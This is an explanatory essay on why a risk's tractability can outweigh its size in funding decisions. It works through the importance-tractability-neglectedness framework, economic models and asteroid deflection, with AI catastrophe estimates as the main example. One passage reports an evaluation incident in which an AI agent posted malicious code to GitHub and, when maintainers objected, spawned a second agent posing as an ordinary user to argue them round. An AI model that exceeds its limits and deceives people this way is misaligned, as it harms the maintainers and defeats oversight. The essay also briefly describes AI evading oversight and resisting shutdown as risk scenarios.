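# Why the tractability of reducing a risk can matter more than its size, with AI risk as the example

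## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Tractability is the extent to which further effort would solve a problem. People who try to prevent disasters weigh it against the size of each risk, meaning how likely the disaster is and how bad it would be. Size tends to get more attention. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), for example, people often trade personal estimates of the probability that it will end in catastrophe. But if nobody knows how to lower a very large risk, and a far smaller one has a cheap remedy, someone with a limited budget may do more good by spending it on the smaller risk.

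A country faces two hypothetical risks over the coming century. One is a volcano with a 10% chance of erupting and killing a million people. Geologists know of no way to prevent the eruption, or to predict it early enough for an evacuation. The other is an old dam above a large city, with a 0.1% chance of collapsing and killing a million people. For $1 million, engineers could strengthen the dam and halve that chance. Should the next million dollars go to the volcano or the dam?

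The volcano is a hundred times larger a risk than the dam, but on these facts the money should still go to the dam. Strengthening the dam lowers the probability of a million deaths by 0.05 percentage points, which saves 500 lives on average. Spending a million dollars on the volcano saves nobody unless it produces a remedy that doesn't yet exist.

The money might still reduce the danger from the volcano if it paid for research. If the research had one chance in a thousand of leading to a method that removed the danger altogether, it would lower the probability of the disaster by 0.01 percentage points and save 100 lives on average, still fewer than spending the money on the dam. At one chance in a hundred, it would save 1,000 lives on average, more than the dam. The break-even point is one chance in 200. Size therefore still matters to the decision. Research on the volcano can be worth funding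 even if it is unlikely to succeed, because the risk is so large, while research on the dam with the same one chance in 200 of removing its danger would save five lives on average.

### Terms

The size of a risk, or risk level, is the probability of the catastrophe if nobody does anything further, together with its severity. For the volcano, that is a 10% chance of a million deaths. An intervention is any action meant to lower a risk, such as a research programme, a way of training AI systems, a law or a treaty. The intervention for the dam costs $1 million.

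Absolute risk reduction is the fall in probability that an intervention causes, measured in percentage points, which is 0.05 for the dam. Relative risk reduction is the same fall as a share of the starting risk, which is 50% for the dam. A relative figure alone can mislead, because halving a risk sounds equally impressive whether it started at 10% or at one in a billion, but the first saves a hundred million times as many lives.

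The marginal effect is the effect of the next unit of effort, and it often differs from the average. Suppose a second million dollars spent on the dam would reduce its risk only from 0.05% to 0.04%. The average reduction over the whole $2 million would be 0.03 percentage points per million, but a donor deciding whether to give the second million would reduce the risk by only 0.01 percentage points.

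An action's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If there was an 80% chance that the government would have strengthened the dam anyway, a donor who pays for the work changes the outcome only in the remaining 20% of cases. The donor's counterfactual effect is then a fifth of 0.05 points, or 0.01 points, leaving aside what the government does with the money it saves.

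An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Reducing the chance of a million deaths by 0.01 percentage points has an expected value of 100 lives. The volcano research offered the same expected value at one chance in a thousand. The likely government spending has therefore eliminated the dam's advantage, although the dam is as dangerous as before and costs the same to strengthen.

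### AI catastrophe and its probability

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of human control or prospects, caused by AI systems or by their misuse. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad routes that worry experts. The first is misuse, where people use very capable systems as weapons, for instance to help make biological or chemical agents. The second is loss of control, where a system evades oversight, copies itself and resists being shut down.

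Misalignment is the usual explanation for why control might fail. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a technique that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Paul Christiano, the researcher behind it, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argue that such training rewards a system for getting a high score, which is different from teaching it to help. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example that Christiano gave in November 2026. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Claude, a model from the developer Anthropic, posted malicious code on the software platform GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers stood in the way, the agent created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request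 was reasonable. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it is an observed case of a system reaching an assigned goal by means nobody wanted.

The two routes need different remedies. Screening customers who ask about pathogens might stop a terrorist but would do nothing about a system that deceives its own developer. A single probability for AI catastrophe therefore combines risks that may differ considerably in tractability.

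Estimates of that probability, informally called p(doom), range from nearly zero to nearly one. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, according to Scribner. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member speaking as a private citizen, said the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports much lower figures from four leading AI models. In September 2026 their median forecast for a global catastrophe caused by AI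 was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The institute's panel of human experts gave 2% by 2050. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is the subject of an article headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

Christiano's estimate for the next twelve months is thus about a thousand times the AI forecasters', but they are forecasting different events. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person would have as little hope of stopping them as of stopping the US military. A takeover might or might not kill many people. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only events that kill at least 10% of the world's population. This difference probably explains some of the gap, but hardly all of it. If only one takeover in ten killed that many people,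 Christiano's 10% would still imply a probability a hundred times the AI forecasters'.

Estimates depend heavily on how the risk is defined, even within one group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the expert panel gave 2% for a catastrophe by 2050 but 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Estimates also vary with the assumed pace of progress, and the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI advances slowly and 1% if it advances rapidly. Some published estimates have no deadline, a weakness that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out in its own list. That list already gave Christiano's estimate as 46%, so the newer part of the November warning is how soon the takeover might come.

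Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience of an event at Harvard with AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, while the audience's median answer before the event fell between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend an event on AI and extinction are unlikely to be typical, and the researchers had answered more than two years earlier, when AI systems were much weaker.

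Some of the disagreement about the risk would remain even if everyone used the same definitions, because people differ on what AI systems' results show about their abilities. Christiano sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows, and cites as one reason the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month, according to Constantin. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) concludes that the same results do not show that AI can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without human direction.

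Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such a number is making a wild guess. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, goes further and asks what the numbers are for. He retells a story from the strategy writer Kees van der Heijden about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who had carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may well have been accurate, but it was little use to them because the company needed to know whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. A funder with a perfectly accurate p(doom) would be in a similar position, knowing how much was at stake but not what a particular million dollars would change.

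### Three readings of the claim

The statement that tractability can matter more than size has at least three meanings, and they need different kinds of support.

1. A risk is worth acting on only if some action would lower it.
2. The value of an action depends on the change it makes in the risk, whatever the starting level.
3. Problems differ more in tractability than in size, so tractability should guide priorities.

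In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk, Garfinkel argues for something like reading 1. Electricity and the steam engine transformed the world, yet it is hard to think what an individual early in their development could have done to make a lasting and foreseeably good difference. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well may have had no useful way to help. On this view, long-term importance is perhaps necessary for leverage over the future, but not sufficient. Garfinkel still put AI safety and governance ahead of most other areas, because there were at least plausible ways to help and, by Garfinkel's count, probably fewer than a hundred people were working on them with the very long term in view.

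In Reading 1, "lower it" must include making the disaster less bad as well as less likely, and "some action" must include research that may or may not find a remedy. Otherwise the volcano would be ruled out too early. Reading 1 also applies only to effort aimed at the risk itself. Someone who took Christiano's coin flip seriously, and saw no way to change the odds, might still sensibly save less for retirement.

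Under reading 2, cutting a risk from 50% to 49% is worth the same as cutting it from 2% to 1%, provided the same thing is at stake, because only the difference between the risk before and after the action counts. Both cuts save the same expected number of lives, even though the first is a relative reduction of 2% and the second of 50%. Two people with very different p(doom)s can therefore agree on what an intervention is worth if they agree on how many percentage points it removes. But no intervention can reduce a risk by more than its starting level, so if the AI forecasters' 0.01% for the next twelve months is right, even a perfect intervention would lower the risk in that period by only 0.01 percentage points.

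Both readings are true almost by arithmetic alone. Anyone who measures actions by their expected value has to accept reading 2, and reading 1 follows from it, since an action that doesn't change the risk has no value as a way of reducing it.

Reading 3 is an empirical claim that arithmetic alone can't settle. The value of spending on a problem is the problem's size multiplied by the share of it that the spending removes. (Tractability in the formal sense is the share solved per proportional increase in resources.) The volcano, with 100,000 expected deaths, is 100 times the size of the dam, with 1,000. If research has a one in a thousand chance of success, a million dollars removes 0.1% of the volcano's risk and 50% of the dam's. The dam's share is 500 times larger, which outweighs the difference in size, so the money prevents more expected deaths at the dam. If the chance is one in a hundred,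 the dam's share is only 50 times larger, and the money prevents more expected deaths at the volcano. According to Reading 3, real problems usually resemble the first case.

The invented example is a single case, which is enough to show that tractability can outweigh size but not how often it does. To find out, someone would have to estimate both quantities for many actual problems and see which varies more. Even a very wide spread in tractability would help a funder only if the funder could tell which problems were tractable before spending the money.

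## Why the value of an action depends on the change in risk

The case for reading 2, that only the change in a risk counts, has three premises. An action is worth the difference it makes to what happens. If all it does is make one disaster less likely, that difference is the fall in probability multiplied by the harm the disaster would do. The size of a risk doesn't determine how much a given action will lower it. So knowing only how large a risk is isn't enough to tell whether a proposed action is worth taking.

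Some people think the value of an action depends on more than its effects. Many people think, for example, that a company that creates a danger has a duty to stop, however little each dollar reduces the risk. That duty gives the company a reason to act, but a donor who had no part in creating the danger still has to choose which risk reduction to fund.

Multiplying the fall in probability by the harm doesn't give the full value of an action that has other effects. A treaty that slows AI development might also delay new medicines. A tsunami warning system reduces harm by giving people time to reach high ground, though it doesn't make a tsunami any less likely. If an action lowers the probability from p₀ to p₁ and the harm from H₀ to H₁, the expected harm it prevents is p₀H₀ − p₁H₁. When the harm stays the same, this simplifies to (p₀ − p₁)H.

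Suppose a billion dollars could lower a 10% risk by 0.001 percentage points, to 9.999%, or a 0.01% risk by 0.009 points, to 0.001%. Either catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Spending the money on the larger risk would save 80,000 lives on average. Spending it on the smaller one would save 720,000, nine times as many, even though that risk was a thousand times smaller. The money would barely change the larger risk, though a funder may still feel uneasy about leaving a 10% chance of extinction alone.

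### How much to spend on prevention

Economists have a standard way to decide how much to spend on reducing a risk. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes the loss smaller. A burglar alarm is self-protection, and a safe that limits what the burglar can take is self-insurance.

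Let L be the loss, e the amount spent on self-protection, and p(e) the probability of the loss, which falls as e rises. A risk-neutral person is one who treats a 10% chance of losing $1,000 as equal to a certain loss of $100. Such a person wants the lowest possible total of spending and expected loss, e + p(e)·L. Spending another dollar is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. At the best amount, the two are equal:

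−p′(e)·L = 1

Here p′(e) is the change in probability per extra dollar. It is negative because spending lowers the risk, which is why the condition has a minus sign. The condition also assumes diminishing returns, meaning each dollar removes less risk than the one before. The level of the risk, p(e), doesn't appear in the condition.

Suppose the owner of a chemical plant would lose $1 billion in an explosion. Spending e million dollars on safety lowers the probability of an explosion to a + 0.02 × exp(−e/5), where a is the part of the risk that no safety measure can remove. The condition then becomes 4 × exp(−e/5) = 1, so the owner should spend about $6.9 million. If a is zero, this spending lowers the risk from 2% to 0.5%. If a is 40%, it lowers the risk from 42% to 40.5%. The owner should spend the same amount in both cases, even though the risk is far higher in the second. Closing the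 plant, however, would lower the risk by 2 percentage points in the first case and 42 in the second.

The level does come back in if the buyer is not risk-neutral. Let u(x) be how much a person values having wealth x, u′(x) the value of one more dollar at that point, and w the person's starting wealth. The condition is then:

−p′(e) × [u(w − e) − u(w − e − L)] = p(e) × u′(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e)) × u′(w − e)

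The left side is the benefit of the last dollar spent on prevention, and the right side is how much the person expects to miss that dollar. Someone who pays for a precaution and suffers the loss anyway is poorer than if they had done nothing, so they miss the money more. A cautious person may therefore spend less on prevention than a risk-neutral one. A single project rarely changes what a dollar is worth to a government or a large foundation, so the simple condition is a fair guide for them.

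### Russian roulette

Captors hold a six-chamber revolver to a prisoner's head and offer to remove one bullet for a price. Removing a bullet lowers the chance of death by one sixth, whether the gun holds four bullets or one. Most people value going from one bullet to none more highly than going from four to three. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, argue that a rational prisoner should pay more to go from four to three.

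Their reason is that money is worth less to someone who dies, and with three bullets still in the gun, the prisoner has a one-half chance of dying anyway. Suppose the prisoner has no heirs to care about, so money is worth nothing after death. Let V be the value of staying alive, in dollars, and m the highest price worth paying. With four bullets, the prisoner survives with probability 2/6, so refusing is worth 2/6 × V. Accepting is worth 3/6 × (V − m). The two are equal when m is a third of V. With one bullet, refusing is worth 5/6 × V and accepting is worth V − m, so m is only a sixth of V.

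The Big Questions' *Another Rationality Test* (2011), a blog post by the economist Steven Landsburg, has a version that is even harder to accept. It compares removing two bullets out of two with removing one out of four. Almost everybody would pay more for the first, as Landsburg did at first, but for a prisoner without heirs they are worth the same. The argument goes in steps:

- Removing both bullets from a six-chamber gun eliminates a one-in-three chance of death. So does removing the only bullet from a three-chamber gun, so the two should have the same price.
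- Now add a 50% chance that the captors will execute the prisoner before the three-chamber game begins. The price should stay the same, since neither the bullet nor the money matters if the execution goes ahead.
- A six-chamber gun with four bullets, only one of them for sale, amounts to the same thing. Half the time one of the other three bullets kills the prisoner. The rest of the time the prisoner faces three chambers, one of which holds the bullet for sale.

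This looks like a counterexample to reading 2, because the prisoner would pay the same in both cases, even though removing two bullets out of two lowers the chance of death by 33 percentage points and removing one out of four lowers it by only 17. A commenter on the post objected that the prices should differ, and calculated them as V/3 and V/6. Landsburg replied that the commenter had subtracted the full payment in the four-bullet case, although half the time the prisoner would be dead and wouldn't miss the money. Removing two bullets has twice the benefit, but each dollar also costs the prisoner twice as much, because with the gun empty he is certain to survive and miss it.

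The argument assumes that a choice shouldn't change when someone adds a chance that the choice will make no difference, and some people reject this principle. In the comments, Landsburg describes it as the only controversial axiom in the standard theory of rational choice. *Zeckhauser's roulette*, a forum post, defends the common answer by appealing to regret. A prisoner who refuses to pay to remove both bullets from a gun holding two, and dies, could have guaranteed survival by paying, whereas a prisoner facing four bullets risks death either way. Fear of regret may matter to the prisoner, but it is a poor reason for a donor to save fewer strangers.

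### Whose money it is

Pratt and Zeckhauser call the influence of the remaining bullets the dead-anyway effect. People who are more likely to die value their money less, so they will give up more of it for the same reduction in risk. In one example, a person with 50 units of wealth would pay 15.7 units to lower the risk of death from 25% to 18.75%. They also describe an opposing high-payment effect, in which people who pay more have less money left and so value it more. A community near a toxic waste dump might pay a total of $1 million to eliminate a tenth of an expected death, but a typical individual who bore that whole 10% risk would be unlikely to pay that much.

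These effects can explain how people spend their own money. To work out whether a government should also pay more per point of risk for people in greater danger, Pratt and Zeckhauser imagine citizens who choose a spending rule before they know which of them will be at high risk. If they all expect the same wealth, they will want the last dollar spent at each level of risk to buy the same reduction, because the money comes from everyone and most of them will survive to have a use for it. The calculation therefore supports reading 2 for public spending. A rescuer with a fixed budget should pay twice as much to remove two bullets out of two as to remove one out of four.

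In *Risk of Death*, Porat and Tabbach (2010) illustrate the gap between private and public value with a patient who has $4 million and no family. The patient spends $500,000 on an operation that raises the chance of survival from 40% to 50%. Apart from the enjoyment of spending money, the patient values being alive at $1 million. Porat and Tabbach conclude that society should spend no more than $100,000 on the operation, which is the 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival multiplied by $1 million. They don't count the enjoyment of spending the fortune because somebody else could enjoy it if the patient died. They also leave out what the patient's life is worth to other people, which would raise the figure.

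Even for private spending, the dead-anyway effect depends on what people want to happen to their money after they die. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) concludes that the effect can reverse for someone who wants to leave a bequest and holds enough wealth in forms that heirs can't inherit. When it does, that person will pay less for a given reduction in risk as the risk rises.

Extinction complicates the rule for public money, because nobody would be left to inherit. A society that will probably not survive gives up less by spending its savings. On the same simple assumptions as for the prisoner, the most that a society should pay for a small reduction r is about rV/(1 − p). At a risk of 50%, this is about twice as much as at a risk of 1%. So the level matters here even for public spending, but a fiftyfold increase in the risk only doubles the price worth paying. Even that is probably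 too much, because people could have enjoyed some of the money before the catastrophe. (The economist Charles Jones has modelled how much a society should spend on AI risk in total, which is a separate question.)

### Paying extra for zero

People often prefer to eliminate one risk entirely, even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. For a study published in 1993, Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther mailed a questionnaire about hazardous waste to legislators, judges and executives of oil and chemical companies, among others. One question asked them to rank three plans for cleaning up two waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two plans would each prevent six cases. The third would prevent only five, but these would include all four at the smaller site. 42% of respondents ranked the third plan above at least one of the others.

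Psychologists call this zero-risk bias. In the survey, choosing the third plan would have meant one more person getting cancer every year. The same bias probably explains much of why people give the common answer to the roulette question, since removing the only bullet leaves the prisoner completely safe.

Sometimes, though, eliminating a risk is worth more than an equal reduction that leaves some of it. After health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, countries could stop vaccinating against it, which they couldn't have done if a few cases a year had remained. A family that knows its well is clean can stop buying bottled water and stop worrying. Anyone comparing two actions should count these benefits, but paying extra to eliminate a risk is a mistake when the extra cost exceeds what they are worth.

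Such biases can affect large budgets. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton examined decisions on 130 sites in Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. They found that regulators' target risk levels depended largely on political factors and on biases in their perception of risk. The regulators also failed to distinguish between current risks to actual residents and potential risks from hypothetical exposure.

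If governments bought risk reduction wherever it was cheapest, the cost of preventing one more death would be similar everywhere. Pratt and Zeckhauser cite a 1992 Office of Management and Budget review of US regulations, in which the cost per death prevented ranged from $100,000 to $107 million. At the lower price, $107 million would prevent 1,070 deaths. But these are average costs, and the cheapest programmes may not have had room to expand, so moving money to them might have prevented fewer deaths than the figures suggest. The range covers only risks that would kill at least one in a thousand of the people exposed. Some regulations that dealt with smaller risks cost considerably more per death prevented, so a small risk isn't necessarily cheap to reduce.

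### Asteroids and vacuum decay

Asteroid impact is a small risk that people know how to reduce. An asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or a chance of about 0.02% per century. Such an impact could disrupt the climate worldwide and cause widespread famine. But with enough warning, a space agency could push one off course.

In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids of this size within ten years, and it reached that goal a few years late. Astronomers have now found more than 95% of them, and none of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The search was cheap for a space programme. NASA's budget for finding near-Earth objects was about $4 million in 2009.

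Astronomers know less about smaller asteroids, which could still destroy a city or a region. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of an estimated 25,000. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor should find many more. NASA is building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, at a cost of more than $1 billion and plans to launch it in 2027 or 2028.

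NASA tested a way to deflect an asteroid on 26 September 2022. A spacecraft called DART, which weighed a little under 600 kilograms, crashed at about six kilometres per second into Dimorphos, an asteroid some 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit, and the collision shortened this by about 33 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds. The mission cost about $325 million.

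The collision changed Dimorphos's speed by only about three millimetres per second, but the effect of a small change grows over time. After ten years, a change of one centimetre per second moves an asteroid more than 3,000 kilometres from where it would have been, and orbital effects can roughly triple that distance. Since the Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, that could be enough to turn a hit into a miss. An asteroid a kilometre wide has about 240 times the mass of Dimorphos, so deflecting it might take many spacecraft or a nuclear explosion.

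The estimated size of a risk can fall without anyone having made the world safer. Once astronomers had found 95% of the largest asteroids and seen that none was on a collision course, the estimated chance of an impact this century fell about twentyfold, to roughly 1 in 100,000, but the surveys hadn't changed any asteroid's path. In February 2025, the estimated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to 3.1%, then fell close to zero within about a week as astronomers observed it further. Someone's p(doom) can likewise fall because of new evidence about AI, without any intervention having worked.

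The surveys were valuable because they might have found an asteroid in time for someone to deflect it. Before they began, the expected reduction in risk was the probability of a collision course, times the probability that the search would find the asteroid in time, times the probability that deflection would then succeed. If these were 0.02%, 95% and, as a guess, 50%, the reduction was about 0.0095 percentage points per century, almost the same as the 0.009 points that a billion dollars removed from the smaller risk in the invented example. DART provided better grounds for the guess about deflection, at least for smaller asteroids. Finding an asteroid early would help mainly with evacuation and storing food if nobody could deflect it, and there might be no time to deflect one if nobody had searched for it.

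Vacuum decay is a natural risk that nobody knows how to affect. Some theories in physics imply that empty space isn't in its lowest possible energy state. If a region dropped into a lower one, the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, with practically no warning. Physicists generally estimate that this won't happen until the universe is vastly older than it is now.

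Suppose those estimates are far too low and the true probability is 1% per century, fifty times that of a large asteroid impact. Even then, as with the volcano, a government could only fund research into a remedy.

### Importance and leverage

Garfinkel's Englishman of 1780 has a similar problem. Even if he foresees the whole of industrialisation, he lacks what Garfinkel calls leverage. To have it, he would need to find something that could go one way or the other, with an outcome that would probably last far into the future and whose good or bad effects he could foresee.

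These conditions fit the calculation of expected value quite closely. If steam power will spread the same way whatever he does, he can't change any probabilities. If he can change something but the effect will fade within a generation, the long-term benefit is small. If he can't tell which changes would be improvements, the good and bad results may cancel out in expectation.

A critic might answer that the Englishman could have done a great deal of good. In 1787 campaigners in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade, and Parliament banned the trade twenty years later. Joining them might have been one of the best things he could do. But he didn't need to foresee industrialisation to see that the slave trade was wrong, so he could have found this opportunity without asking which change would be the largest.

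In the talk, Garfinkel was responding to the "AI is a big deal" argument. According to this argument, the long-term future matters most, technology will probably make it very different, and AI is likely to be among the most transformative technologies, so working on AI must be a good way to influence the future. Garfinkel finds much of this convincing, but not the final step, which holds only if there is some particular outcome that people could change. Garfinkel considers three candidates: wars that AI makes more likely, accidents with advanced systems, and decisions about AI that become permanent.

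Garfinkel points out that few decisions in history have lasted for centuries and had effects that people could have predicted. The major religions are probably the most prominent examples of lasting choices. Garfinkel therefore doubted in 2018 that anyone would soon make truly irreversible decisions about AI, even if progress was rapid. If Christiano is right about the chance of an AI takeover within three years, such decisions may be much closer than Garfinkel expected. That would make the question more urgent, but someone would still have to identify an action that improved the odds.

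### What a small risk can't justify

A risk can't be reduced by more than its size, and this limit matters more as budgets grow. In the invented example, the first billion dollars lowers the smaller risk from 0.01% to 0.001%. A second billion could remove at most the remaining 0.001 percentage points, which is no more than it would remove from the larger risk. If the larger risk keeps falling by 0.001 points per billion, a funder with $1 billion should spend all of it on the smaller risk, while a funder with $100 billion should spend nearly all of it on the larger one.

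The size of a risk also determines which expensive measures are worth considering. Suppose a society would value avoiding a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, somewhat less than ten years of the world's economic output, and a worldwide pause in AI development would cost it $1 trillion. If the risk is 0.01%, eliminating it completely is worth $100 billion, so the pause costs ten times the most it could be worth. If the risk is 10%, the pause is worth its cost as long as it reduces the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, a hundredth of the total.

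These two levels match Christiano's estimate for the coming year and the AI forecasters' median, although those refer to different events. Two people who held such different views about the same catastrophe could still agree on cheap measures. A $10 million project that reduced the risk by 0.00001 percentage points would be worth $100 million to both of them, although it would remove a thousandth of the risk for the person who believes it is 0.01% and a millionth for the other. To agree about the pause, they would have to resolve at least some of their disagreement about the size of the risk, because the person who believes it is 0.01% should oppose the pause however effective it is.

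## Tractability as the return on extra effort

Nobody can look up how many lives an extra million dollars would save at a real dam or volcano. People who choose between causes often estimate it from three other quantities: how large the problem is, how much of it further effort would solve, and how much effort it already receives. This approach comes from philanthropy and is called the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework.

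The charity evaluator GiveWell (2013) had begun looking for causes, rather than single charities, to recommend to large donors. It wanted causes that combined humanitarian significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy". In 2014 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky applied similar criteria to political causes in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*: how much good a victory would do, how likely one was, and how many advocates were already pushing for it.

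These were informal judgements. According to *ITN framework*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a quantitative version of the framework in late 2014. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours later adopted it. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that the organisation had been scoring "solvability", its word for tractability, qualitatively. In 2017 it redefined the term as the percentage of a problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it.

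### The three ratios

In the quantitative version, each factor is a ratio:

- importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The product is good done per extra dollar.

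In the dam and volcano example, suppose the dam's owner has so far spent $1 million on its safety, and governments have spent $100 million on volcano research. As before, another million dollars would remove half of the dam's risk or, on average, 0.1% of the volcano's.

| | Dam | Volcano |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved per 1% of the problem solved | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share solved per 1% more resources | 0.5% | 0.1% |
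| Increase in resources per extra $1 million | 100% | 1% |
| Lives saved per extra $1 million | 500 | 100 |

The totals are the same as before, but tractability explains only part of the 500-fold difference in the share of risk removed. In the formal sense, the dam is five times more tractable than the volcano. The remaining factor of 100 comes from neglectedness, because a million dollars doubles the money spent on the dam but adds only 1% to the money spent on the volcano.

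The same split works for any problem. Let I be the value of solving all of it, R the resources devoted to it so far, and s(R) the share that those resources solve. An extra dollar is then worth:

I × s′(R) = I × [R × s′(R)] × [1/R]

The first bracket is tractability and the second is neglectedness.

### Why a product can't rank its factors

Doubling any one of the three factors doubles the result, so the formula gives tractability and size equal weight. Which of them matters more in choosing between problems depends on which varies more from one problem to the next. Similarly, a field's area depends equally on its length and width, but if all the fields in a district are about 100 metres wide and their lengths run from 10 metres to 10 kilometres, a buyer who wants the largest should compare their lengths.

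Whether tractability matters more than size also depends on how well people can measure each. Suppose problems typically differ from the average by a factor of about three in tractability and 100 in size, and estimates of either are typically wrong by a factor of ten. If a problem scores 100 times the average on tractability, most of that score is probably error. On standard statistical assumptions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), the best guess is that the problem is about 2.5 times as tractable as the average. A problem that scores 100 times the average on size is probably about 40 times as large as the average.

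80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes tractability as typically the hardest of the three criteria to score, because it requires predicting the future. In 2014 Karnofsky thought it was generally possible to pick out unusually tractable and unusually intractable political causes, but not to make finer distinctions. If one of the three criteria turns out to be "more robustly detectable" than the others, a funder could reasonably rely on it more.

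Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell's project. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that over the last decade the organisation has come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it found difficult to assess over the medium term. One of its examples is the campaign to allow more housing in American cities, which it funded early, when the field looked intractable. The campaign has since won major reforms in New York and California. A funder's own successes are a selective sample, because it is less likely to cite causes that looked hopeless and stayed that way. Still, Coefficient Giving has investigated hundreds of causes, and its judgement goes against reading 3, the claim that problems differ more in tractability than in size.

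### The hundredfold range

80,000 Hours scores problems with tables in which every two points stand for one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The scale table covers eight orders of magnitude, from saving three lives to eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics. The neglectedness table covers six, from $100 billion a year in spending down to $100,000. The solvability table covers only four, from problems where doubling the effort solves 0.01% of the problem to those where it solves all of it.

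Thomas Kwa, in a 2022 post that EA Forum's *Tractability* lists as further reading, argues that even four orders of magnitude is too many. Kwa thinks that in practice tractability varies by two or three orders of magnitude among the problems that people spend time analysing. Kwa assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Kwa's baseline is a problem that one doubling has a 10% chance of solving.

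A problem one-tenth as tractable as this has a 1% chance of being solved with each doubling of resources. Reaching a 10% chance would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Kwa doubts that many solvable problems are this difficult. With a thousand times the resources, humanity would surely have a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis.

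At the other end, a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be almost completely solved by a single doubling. Kwa thinks such problems are rarely also large and neglected. Most problems worth considering therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline on either side, a hundredfold range.

Kwa's figures for AI and nuclear war illustrate this. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at roughly 0.1% over the next century, while many AI alignment researchers put the risk from advanced AI at around 30%. If the same future is at stake, AI is 300 times as large a problem. AI would still deserve more money even if it were 100 times less tractable, which would put it at the very bottom of Kwa's range and nuclear war at the very top. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, discusses equalising marginal returns,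 which means moving money between causes until the last dollar does equal good in each. With logarithmic returns, this makes spending proportional to importance times tractability, so in this extreme case AI should get three times as much as nuclear war.

Cotton-Barratt had reached a similar conclusion in 2014, suggesting that tractability may matter less than the other two factors because the amount of work still needed enters the formula only through its logarithm. One of the examples is nuclear fusion. If the world spends $5 billion a year on it, a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time people have invested 100 times the resources so far, then an extra dollar is worth:

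(1,000 / 5) × 0.5 / ln(100) ≈ $22

These inputs are rough guesses, but the result isn't very sensitive to the last one. If reaching the same 50% chance took 10,000 times the resources, the dollar would still be worth about $11.

If Kwa is right, tractability varies by a factor of about 100, while size can vary by a factor of millions. This is the best case against reading 3, but two things weaken it.

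The eight orders of magnitude for scale come from a scoring table that includes problems whose solution would save only three lives, which nobody choosing between AI and nuclear war would consider. Kwa narrows the range of tractability by looking only at problems that people take seriously. The range of scale should be narrowed in the same way, and might then be much closer to a hundredfold.

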